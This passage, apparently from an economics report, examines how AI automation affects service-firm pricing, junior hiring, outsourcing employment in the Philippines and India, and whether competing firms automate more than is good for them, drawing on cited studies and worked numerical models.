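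The partners' gain was also immediate, whereas the firm in the five-year example makes a loss first. A partnership can raise this year's profit by employing fewer staff for the same amount of work, and find out years later that it has trained too few people to become managers. PwC's results are therefore better evidence of what partners' pay rewards than of whether the firm has changed how it works.

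The big accounting firms are still growing worldwide. PwC's revenue rose 3.5% in local currency to $60.2bn (Bramwell, 2026, *PwC Global Revenue Exceeds $60 Billion in FY 2026*), and Deloitte's rose 3.8% to $74.5bn (Bramwell, 2026, *Deloitte Sees 5.7% Increase in Global Revenue During FY 2026*). Their partners are therefore not yet under pressure from falling revenue to give up a year's profit.

### An order of steps

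The order of the steps matters because some are hard to reverse. A firm can end a trial in a week, but it can't quickly rehire experienced people or raise a price it has cut. It should also record how long its work takes before it introduces AI, so that it has something to compare the results with.

| Step | Go faster if | Slow down or stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Record hours, costs and mistakes for each kind of work | Clients start asking about AI savings | Staff can't agree on what counts as finished work |
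| Try AI on one kind of fixed-price work, with clients' consent | The full cost per job falls, including checks and corrections | Mistakes, complaints or repeat work increase |
| Change commissions, utilisation targets and partners' pay | Partners or sales staff keep suitable work out of the trial | The guarantees cost more than the expected gain |
| Offer new prices, starting with contracts near renewal | Clients seek rival bids, or new clients sign up | Discounts exceed the fall in costs |
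| Reduce paid hours, first by not replacing people who leave | Recorded hours have stayed lower for several months | Overtime, delays or resignations rise |
| Merge the new service with the old one, or close the old one | Main clients choose the new service when offered both | Clients still pay more for the old one |

The firm should change pay before it changes prices across the business, because otherwise the people who negotiate with clients can block the new prices. If it bills by the hour, it should also agree a new price before AI spreads to most of the work. Staff cuts should come late, because early figures can overstate the hours saved, as they did at Commonwealth Bank.

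During the changeover, the firm should compare the old business's profit with the forecast. In the five-year example, a firm that holds on is forecast to earn $10m in the second year. If it actually earns $12m, it has more time than it thought and can run longer trials. If it earns $7m, the decline has come a year earlier than forecast, and the firm should introduce the new prices sooner, while it still has profits to pay for the change.

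## What happens to the people who do the work?

A firm may be able to reduce paid hours without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. The people who lose most are then those it would otherwise have hired, many of them young and looking for a first job. American payroll data fit this pattern, but results from other countries are mixed, and AI isn't the only possible cause.

### Why hiring falls first

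A firm can reduce its staff by hiring fewer people, leaving posts empty when people quit or retire (attrition), making people redundant, or moving work to another country.

Small changes in the number of staff a firm needs can cause large changes in hiring. Suppose 150 of the example firm's 1,000 employees leave each year and it normally replaces them all. If AI reduces the staff it needs by 100 in a year, it hires only 50 people. Its workforce falls by 10%, but its hiring falls by two-thirds. If jobs elsewhere become scarce and only 120 people leave, it hires 20.

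A sudden drop in work is harder to absorb. If the example firm needs only 700 people from now on, it can stop hiring and wait for 300 to leave, or make 300 redundant at once. If average pay is $50,000 and redundancy pay is six months' salary, the redundancies would cost $7.5m.

| Staff leaving each year | Time to fall from 1,000 to 700 | Pay for staff the firm doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2 years 2 months | $15.5m |
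| 40% | 8 months | $4.9m |

A firm that needs fewer people after automating can wait for staff to leave instead of making them redundant. Waiting costs less if 40% of staff leave each year, a rate more typical of call centres than of law firms. A firm with low turnover has more reason to make people redundant, unless its work shrinks slowly enough for departures to keep up.

Official statistics can easily miss people who were never hired. Layoff figures leave them out, and the American unemployment rate generally counts people without work only if they have looked for it in the past four weeks. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, also counted graduates aged 22 to 25 who wanted a job but weren't searching, which raised the group's unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points. They still found no significant increase in unemployment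 in summer 2026 compared with the previous four summers. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in work for graduates, but both measures count a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and is working in a shop as employed.

Another approach is to compare employment with its earlier trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. The size of this shortfall, about 4.5%, depends on the years used for the trend. White-collar employment has actually fallen by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

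### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on AI and junior jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning the share of their tasks that a language model could help someone do in half the time or less. A task that would also need extra software counts as half a task.

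Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

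The employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs comes from reduced hiring. These workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, whereas layoffs would have made them more likely to leave. The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to augment their own work.

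Some of the gap may have other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then adjusted for other differences between them.

| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 |

The education result is hard to interpret. If the pandemic left graduates less prepared, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI, and 9 points would be the better estimate. But AI is good at what people learn from courses and textbooks, so adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's effect.

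Jobs exposed to AI boomed early in the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. The relative position of young workers in these jobs rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by late 2022, only reversed the earlier rise.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was only 2 points in a national survey, compared with 13 in the ADP data. But in professional, information and financial services, which include law, accounting, consulting and IT, it was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. The ADP results may therefore exaggerate the problem for young Americans in general while describing these industries fairly well.

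### Are the firms that adopt AI cutting junior jobs?

If AI is causing the fall in junior jobs, the fall should be largest at the firms that use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tested this with LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

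Junior employment at firms that adopted AI started to fall in early 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters, compared with firms that hadn't. Senior employment continued on its earlier path. The drop in junior employment came mainly from slower hiring, and fewer juniors left than before.

The fall began very soon after ChatGPT's release, probably before AI could do much of a junior's job. In their May 2026 version, Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for roles they expected to automate later. If those firms were too optimistic about AI, some hiring could return. But AI agents have become much more capable since, which makes a full recovery less likely.

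In Denmark, by contrast, workers who used chatbots had almost the same pay and hours as similar workers who didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, accounting and law, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Early-career employment in exposed jobs did fall, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

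The two studies define adoption differently. Telling staff they may use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring someone to build AI into the firm's work, and it is closer to augmentation. The Danish records also end before current AI agents appeared.

Comparing adopters with other employers is also less reliable when work is outsourced. If a bank buys an AI agent and sends fewer calls to the contractor that runs its call centre, the jobs disappear at the contractor, which may not have adopted AI. A study that looked only at each employer's own use of AI would count those job losses as unrelated to AI.

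### Why do results differ between countries?

*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) found almost no effect in Norway. It also summarises a Swedish study that repeated the American analysis. *신입 채용 감소, AI 때문인가 경기 때문인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Bank of Korea found a large fall in young people's jobs in South Korea.

| Country | Data up to | Age group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
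| United States (ADP) | June 2026 | 22–25 | Exposed jobs 19% below the level of keeping pace |
| Sweden | June 2025 | 22–25 | 5.5% fall in the most exposed jobs |
| Norway | February 2026 | 21–30 | No clear fall in the most exposed jobs |
| South Korea | June 2026 | Young people | 285,000 fewer jobs in four years, 94% of them in highly exposed industries |

The age groups explain part of the difference. In the ADP data, the gap for people aged 26 to 30 was only about 5 points and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Norway's wider age group combines these people with younger ones, so it could hide a fall among the youngest. The Norwegian figures also cover nearly all private-sector employees, including those at new firms, whereas the main ADP sample is limited to a fixed set of mostly larger firms.

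The Korean total is hard to compare because the number of young Koreans is falling. But the share of people aged 15 to 29 with a job also fell, by one percentage point in the year to August 2026, so the shrinking population can't be the only cause. Jobs for people in their fifties in the same exposed industries rose by 173,000.

Researchers disagree most about interest rates. Central banks raised them in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing makes firms cautious about hiring. The Swedish researchers attribute part of the decline there to higher rates. According to Lee, the New York Fed found that advertisements for exposed jobs began falling before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied to such arguments in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026). They accept that rates affect total employment but doubt that rates explain why entry-level hiring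 fell most in exposed jobs. The gap between exposed and other jobs has also kept widening since rates stopped rising. However, their measure of sensitivity to rates mostly reflects goods-producing industries, such as construction, so it could miss an effect on software firms or consultancies.

Norway doesn't fit either explanation well. Its central bank raised its rate from zero to 4.5%, and Norwegians are among the world's heaviest users of AI, yet its exposed young workers show no clear decline. Strong job protection may have slowed the change, or employers may have used AI mainly to help existing staff. In the United States, AI probably accounts for some of the fall in junior hiring, but we can't tell from these studies how much.

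### Who trains the next senior staff?

A firm that hires fewer juniors saves money now but has fewer experienced people later. Suppose an accounting firm recruits 100 graduates a year and ten of them become senior managers after eight years. If it halves its intake and promotes the same share, only five will, and it won't notice the shortage for eight years. It could still promote ten of the 50, but it would have to be less selective.

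Each firm also has a reason to leave the training to others. Suppose a junior costs $80,000 a year, including supervision, and used to bring in $90,000 by doing routine work, so training paid for itself. If AI takes over some of that work and the junior's revenue falls to $70,000, the firm loses $10,000 a year, or $30,000 over three years of training. If one recruit in ten becomes a senior manager, the firm loses $300,000 for each senior manager it trains. If hiring one from a rival costs an extra $150,000, the firm will prefer to hire.

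If every firm hires senior managers instead of training them, there won't be enough to hire. Their pay will rise until training is worthwhile again, but the new recruits will take another eight years to become senior. O'Dowd says in Bloomberg Government that firms are already hiring more senior people from outside the profession, though he gives no figures. Such hiring helps an individual firm but doesn't train more people.

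In principle, juniors could pay for their own training by accepting lower salaries at first and earning the money back later in their careers. The ADP records show no sign of this so far. Starting salaries for young people have changed in much the same way in jobs exposed to AI as in other jobs. Firms could also require people who leave early to repay part of their training costs, or promise a large bonus to those who stay, but the first would make the job less attractive and the second would make it more expensive for the firm.

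Another solution is to give juniors harder work sooner, with AI to help them. Less experienced customer service agents gained the most from AI assistance, so this may be possible in some jobs. But firms that adopted AI seem to be shrinking the junior role more than redesigning it. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that these firms had removed AI-exposed tasks from their junior job advertisements without clearly adding tasks that used to belong to senior staff.

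The shortage could be smaller than the example suggests. AI may reduce the number of senior managers a firm needs, and many juniors used to leave before promotion anyway. Still, a firm that hires too few juniors can't quickly correct the mistake, because new hires would need eight years to gain the missing experience.

### The Philippines and India

AI could severely affect places that depend on outsourced work. The Philippine outsourcing industry, mostly call centres and back-office services, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Its largest segment, which includes the call centres, added roughly 60,000 workers that year and reached 1.68 million (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026). The industry as a whole aims to employ 1.97 million people in 2026 (Ayeng, *IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast*, 2026).

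However, employment is growing more slowly than revenue. In 2023, revenue grew 9.2% and employment 8.2%. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) gives forecasts of 5.3% and 3.6% for 2026. The industry association has replaced its target of 2.5 million workers by 2028 with two scenarios, described in Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). The last row of the table is derived from the other two.

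| | 2025 | 2028, slower growth | 2028, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40.3bn | $43.3bn | $50.5bn |
| Workers | 1.89 million | 1.85 million | 2.14 million |
| Revenue per worker | $21,300 | $23,400 | $23,600 |

Revenue per worker rises by 10% or 11% in both scenarios, so the difference in jobs comes almost entirely from how much work foreign clients buy. Revenue has to grow by a little over 3% a year to keep employment steady. If AI raised revenue per worker by 20%, revenue would have to grow by more than 6% a year, which is faster than the industry expects to grow this year.

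American politicians could also reduce this demand, through a bill in Congress and proposals from the telecoms regulator that would discourage companies from sending calls abroad. But the jobs wouldn't necessarily return with the calls. In the earlier call-centre example, replacing offshore staff with AI lost money, while replacing better-paid staff saved it. A rule that forced the centre to move back to America would therefore give it a reason to automate.

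India's largest IT companies are still hiring graduates but aren't replacing all the experienced staff they lose. This is nearly the reverse of the American pattern. One possible reason is that Indian graduates are cheap to employ, while staff with ten years' experience earn much more for work that AI can increasingly do.

CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that outsourcing employs millions of people across the two countries. Freelancers who sell similar services online have even less protection, because a client can stop sending them work without dismissing anyone. For *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20, who reported changes in their tasks and stronger competition. The sample is too small to estimate lost income.

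### Notice and consultation

Many countries make employers give warning of large job cuts. American federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice before closing a site or making a mass layoff of 50 or more people there. British employers that plan at least 20 redundancies at one site within 90 days must consult staff representatives for at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if they plan 100 or more.

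These rules give people time to look for work and a chance to question the employer's reasons. But they don't apply when a firm stops recruiting, which seems to be how most firms are adjusting to AI. Strict rules may even shift more of the harm onto applicants, because a firm has more reason not to hire people if it would find it hard to dismiss them later. Hernæs and Kostøl cite a study of 39 countries in which AI exposure reduced job advertisements more where employment protection was stronger.

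In the Philippines, employers can also put workers on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without ending their employment. Workers accuse the American call-centre company TTEC of doing this to at least 1,500 people after it lost a contract with Verizon, according to Ammachchi. Ammachchi doesn't link the lost contract to AI, but the case shows how workers can lose work without appearing in layoff figures. Unions want a new law to close what they consider a loophole.

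Unions can also check whether the work has disappeared, as one did at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. A union could ask for workload and overtime figures before any cuts, or negotiate an agreement to reduce staff only through attrition. Such an agreement would cost little at the call centre that loses 40% of its staff each year, but at the firm that loses 15% it could cost twice as much as redundancy pay. Neither measure would protect people who haven't been hired yet.

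### Retraining and new roles

Staff who move to other jobs in the same firm avoid unemployment, and their employer already knows what they can do. In Denmark, workers who used chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation, often to IT support or office work. Pay for those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than for other employed workers. But people who learn new tools early may already be more ambitious or adaptable, so AI may not have caused the whole difference. Too few workers moved to raise average pay among chatbot users.

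Retraining for a new employer works better when there is a definite job at the end. In 2022 the economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that trained people for particular industries, and found substantial, lasting gains in earnings. The programmes selected applicants carefully, worked with employers and mainly served people on low pay, so they may do less for a laid-off accountant who has to match a higher salary.

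In The Straits Times, the economist JC Punongbayan asks what Philippine workers are supposed to "upskill into". Punongbayan wants public training to prepare people for jobs that employers need to fill, and the government to judge it by whether people find work, stay in it and earn more. That standard is harder to meet than a count of certificates, and AI makes it harder still because a course can go out of date before it ends. Former telephone operators often ended up in lower-paid work even though the economy was creating other jobs, so a low unemployment rate alone wouldn't prove that retraining had succeeded.

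Punongbayan also proposes paid apprenticeships for recruits whose simpler tasks AI has taken over. In the accounting example, a subsidy of $10,000 a year would cover what the firm loses on each junior. But a subsidy for every junior would also pay for people the firm would have hired anyway. If the firm would hire 50 juniors without the subsidy and 60 with it, the government spends $600,000 a year for ten extra places, or $60,000 each.

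## Could firms automate more than is good for them all?

Workers who lose their jobs to automation spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on firms other than the one that replaced them. In two economic models from 2026, competing firms could therefore automate too much. Neither model uses data to estimate the size of this effect, so the results depend heavily on the assumptions. The innovator's dilemma is the opposite worry, that established firms automate too little.

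### Each firm keeps its savings and shares the lost sales

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a market with *N* identical firms. A firm that gives a task to AI saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The worker who did the task replaces only part of the lost wage with other income and spends less in this market. Each automated task reduces the market's total sales by ℓ. Because the firms share sales equally, the firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/*N*.

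Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, converting the next one costs an extra *k*α. The firm stops when this cost uses up its gain, so it automates a share

(*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

If the firms chose together to maximise their combined profit, they would count all the lost sales, and each would automate only

(*s* − ℓ)/*k*

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, so *s* is 0.7. Workers spend half their income in this market and replace 30% of any lost pay, so each automated task reduces sales by half of 0.7, or 0.35. With *k* at 1 and five firms, each firm bears only a fifth of that loss, or 0.07, and automates 63% of its tasks. The best rate for the five firms together is 35%. A single firm with no rivals would also choose 35%, because it would bear the whole loss.

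This joint optimum reflects only the owners' interests. Workers' total income falls by about a quarter when firms automate 35% of tasks and by 44% when they automate 63%, so anyone who also cared about workers would want even less automation.

### Why an agreement fails and a tax works

The five firms could agree to stop at 35%, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. The table shows the change in one firm's profit, as a percentage of its original payroll, compared with no automation at any firm.

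| | The other four automate 35% | The other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm automates 35% | +6.1% | −1.7% |
| The firm automates 63% | +10.0% | +2.2% |

Each of the five firms earns more by automating 63% of its work, whatever the others do. But when all five do so, each gains 2.2% instead of the 6.1% it could have gained if they had all automated less. If three of the five agreed to limit automation, those three would still automate 49% of their work. Firms also can't easily check how much of a rival's work AI does.

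A basic income doesn't change the choice either. It gives everyone the same amount whether or not a firm automates, so it raises sales equally in both cases. A tax on profits takes the same percentage at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same.

A tax on each automated task does change how much the firm automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set the tax equal to the sales its rivals lose when the firm automates a task, which is 0.28 in the example. The firm's gain from the first task falls from 0.63 to 0.35, so it stops after automating 35% of its tasks. Unless the government returned the money, the tax would cost the firm 9.8% of its original payroll, more than the 6.1% it gains. If the government instead spent the money on retraining, and workers then replaced 60% of their lost pay, ℓ would fall to 0.2 and the tax to 0.16.

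Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas overstate their result when they say that only such a tax can fix the problem. Even in their model, if laid-off workers replaced all their lost pay, ℓ would be zero and firms would choose the joint optimum without a tax. Severance pay and wage insurance also help because they replace lost pay and go only to people who lose work.

### Salaried teams or AI paid by use

In the first model, automating more is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do, but in the second, the best choice depends on what they do. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a region of law offices, design studios and other service firms that all use AI already. Each can keep a full team of specialists to work with the AI or let the AI replace part of the team. Clients pay more for the full team's work, so AI fees take a smaller share of each sale. But the firm has to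 pay salaries even when business is slow, while it pays for AI only as it uses it.

Suppose a firm with a full team keeps 90% of its sales after AI fees and has a payroll of $10m, while an automated firm keeps 80% and has a payroll of $5m. With the full team, the firm keeps an extra 10% of sales but spends an extra $5m on payroll, so the team is more profitable than automation only if sales exceed $50m.

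A firm's sales depend partly on whether other firms automate. Suppose each firm sells $45m to clients outside the region, and workers spend 80% of their pay on local services. Sales per firm are $53m if every firm keeps its team and $49m if every firm automates. The region has so many firms that one firm's choice barely affects these figures.

| Firm's profit before other costs, $m | Others keep their teams | Others automate |
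|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its team | 37.7 | 34.1 |
| The firm automates | 37.4 | 34.2 |

Both outcomes are stable. A firm loses $0.3m by automating when the others keep their teams, and $0.1m by rebuilding its team when the others have automated. Yet every firm earns $3.5m more if they all keep their teams than if they all automate.

Teams are profitable as long as more than a quarter of the firms have one, because sales then exceed $50m. But firms can't reorganise every month, so each has to guess how the market will change before its next chance to do so. Banerjee and Wang show that firms with the same starting point may rebuild if they expect growth and automate if they expect decline, and either expectation can prove correct.

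The trap needs fairly specific conditions. In the example, it exists only if outside sales are between $42m and $46m. Keeping a team is always more profitable above that range and never below it. If AI improved slightly, so that an automated firm kept 81% of its sales instead of 80%, a team would be more profitable only if outside sales exceeded about $56m, which they never do. As in the problem Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe, every firm would then automate regardless of what the others did, and each would earn $34.7m, still less than the $37.7m they would each earn if all kept teams.

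When both outcomes are stable, Banerjee and Wang propose payments from automated firms to firms with teams. If one firm in ten still had a team, each automated firm would pay about $0.3m a year and each firm with a team would receive about $2.9m. The payments balance, so the government spends nothing. They stop once every firm has a team, whereas the tax on automation has to continue for as long as laid-off workers fail to replace their lost pay.

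Carmakers already make payments of this kind. Under rules in California and China, those that sell too few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more. From 2023 to 2025, Tesla sold $6.5bn of credits under these and similar schemes. But a regulator can count electric cars more easily than it can tell whether a law office has a real team or is only keeping people on the payroll to collect the payment. Rebuilding teams also costs money, and Banerjee and Wang find that it may not be worthwhile once too few are left.

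### Do workers buy what their firms sell?

The five-firm example assumes that workers spend half their income in the market where they work, which is far too high for most labour-heavy service firms. A paralegal spends very little on legal services, and a call-centre agent doesn't buy customer support. If workers spent 2% of their income in their own market, each firm would automate 69.7% of its tasks and the joint optimum would be 68.6%, so the excess automation would almost disappear.

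Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at one market understates the damage, because laid-off workers also spend less in other markets. That is true, but a model of the whole economy also has to account for the money that firms save, some of which goes to other firms.

Exporters are an even clearer exception. An engineer who loses a job in Bengaluru wasn't buying software services from Infosys. Automation by the outsourcers could still hurt local shops, accountants and lawyers. Banerjee and Wang include this case, in which one industry automates because AI is cheaper regardless of local demand, and firms in other industries then cut their teams because their customers have less to spend.

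Re-employment can remove the trap entirely. In the regional example, sales stay above $50m if laid-off workers quickly replace more than a quarter of their lost pay and keep spending it locally. American telephone operators often moved to lower-paid work or stopped working, so it isn't safe to assume that people who lose their jobs will replace all of their lost pay. Where firms mainly stop hiring, the outcome depends on how quickly young people find other work.

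### Where do the savings go?

In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Albrecht (2026) objects to the idea that lost wages vanish. Every dollar of output is income for someone. If profits rise as wages fall, owners spend some of the money and save the rest, which can pay for investment such as data centres. Lower prices also leave buyers with more to spend on other things. Albrecht was answering Citrini Research's fictional account of an AI crisis in 2028, not either of these models. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's argument requires only that income move to people who spend less of it in the same market.

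The first model is weak on prices. Its basic version assumes that AI does the same amount of work for less money. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let AI produce more per task, each firm automates even more in the hope of taking sales from its rivals, but none gains share because they all do the same. Prices also fall, so customers get more for their money. The authors accept that their measure misses this benefit because it counts money instead of goods. Firms could therefore automate more than is good for their own profits and still leave their customers better off.

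Even if owners spent half their profits in the market, each of the five firms would automate 58% instead of 63%. In a briefing on AI, Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, says an extra dollar of stock-market wealth usually raises spending by about two cents. An extra dollar of annual profit can raise a company's value by $20 if investors expect the profit to last, which would mean 40 cents of extra spending a year. Owners therefore probably spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, but well above zero.

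Local ownership can make the second model's trap worse. If residents owned all the firms and spent 80% of their profits locally, outside sales of $16m would support total sales of $57m per firm if firms kept their teams and $44m if they automated. The gap is much wider than before because automated firms send more of their revenue to an AI company elsewhere, and that money no longer circulates locally.

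In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas works out when lost spending could shrink a whole economy. In one example, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 5%, owners spend only 20 cents of each extra dollar and nobody invests the savings. Output falls by 48%. Imas thinks these conditions are too extreme to expect, partly because people keep finding new things to buy, but thinks weaker versions could slow growth. Imas would give everyone a stake in companies through a public investment fund, arguing that this would support spending without discouraging investment, which a tax on AI companies might do.

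### Can governments replace the lost spending?

Neither model includes a central bank, which could respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study the same problem in a model of a whole economy. In their model, automation can cause a slump even as productivity rises if policy doesn't react, but the same automation causes a boom if the central bank keeps everyone employed. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's terms, a policy that replaced all the lost spending would reduce ℓ to zero. A fixed basic income can't do this, because it doesn't rise when firms automate more.

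The central bank would face two difficulties. When firms need less labour, wages have to fall relative to prices to keep everyone employed. Employers seldom cut pay in money terms, so the bank has to let prices rise faster. Later, spending may be so weak that even an interest rate of zero is too high. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which makes people cheaper to hire and supports their income. They don't predict a slump. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, add that interest rates affect spending in every industry, so a central bank can't target help at the industries losing jobs.

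Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that firms could avoid a national tax on automation by moving the automated work abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that a levy on the value of AI services keeps its revenue when the computers move abroad, while a tax based on where the servers are loses it. This finding doesn't show that the levy would keep anyone employed.

### What the data show so far

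There is little sign yet of layoffs large enough to test either model. Cameron (2026) reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that, according to economists at Goldman Sachs, AI has not yet caused a wave of layoffs. They expect little hiring and few dismissals through 2027, and larger effects from AI after that.

In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) uses a model with freely adjusting prices to examine whether automation would raise or lower long-run consumption in the United States. The result depends on how productive AI is, whether workers can move into skilled jobs and who owns the profits. A rough comparison with American data puts the economy near the boundary between the two outcomes. But Bayraktar chose the assumptions of the bad case as a stress test, so this is weak evidence that consumption will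 fall. Even a fall would not prove that firms had automated more than was good for them.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest treating falling profits during mass layoffs as a sign of excessive automation, since cheaper technology normally raises profits. This would be a poor test for service firms, because hourly billing or price competition could reduce both profits and jobs even if every laid-off worker immediately found a new job. Falling sales at businesses that serve households in places with many layoffs would be better evidence.

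### Too little automation or too much?

The innovator's dilemma differs from these two models in who loses sales when a firm automates. In the dilemma, the incumbent loses its own sales, so it may hold back even when clients would gain. In the models, most of the lost sales belong to other firms, so each firm automates even when all of them would gain by holding back. More competition leads to more automation in both accounts. This benefits clients when it overcomes an incumbent's reluctance, but harms firms when it leads each one to ignore the sales that others lose.

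A firm is more likely to automate too little if it has large profits to protect, bills by the hour and faces few new rivals. Large American law firms fit this description as long as clients keep accepting higher rates. Firms are more likely to automate too much when many of them can rent the same AI and they sell largely to local workers who may not find new income quickly if they lose their jobs. This describes a town's accountants and design studios better than it describes an offshore call centre.

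Incumbents in the same industry may also delay automation for years, then automate at around the same time once entrants take their clients. The harm to other firms would depend on how much spending fell at that point, so a sudden change could do more damage than a gradual one that gave people time to find other work.

The remedies conflict, however. In the earlier example of the replacement effect, only the entrant gained enough to justify automating, with $2m a year to spare. An automation tax of more than $2m a year would keep the entrant out, and neither firm would automate. If little of the workers' pay had come back to the industry as sales, the tax would protect the incumbent's old way of working and leave clients paying the old price.
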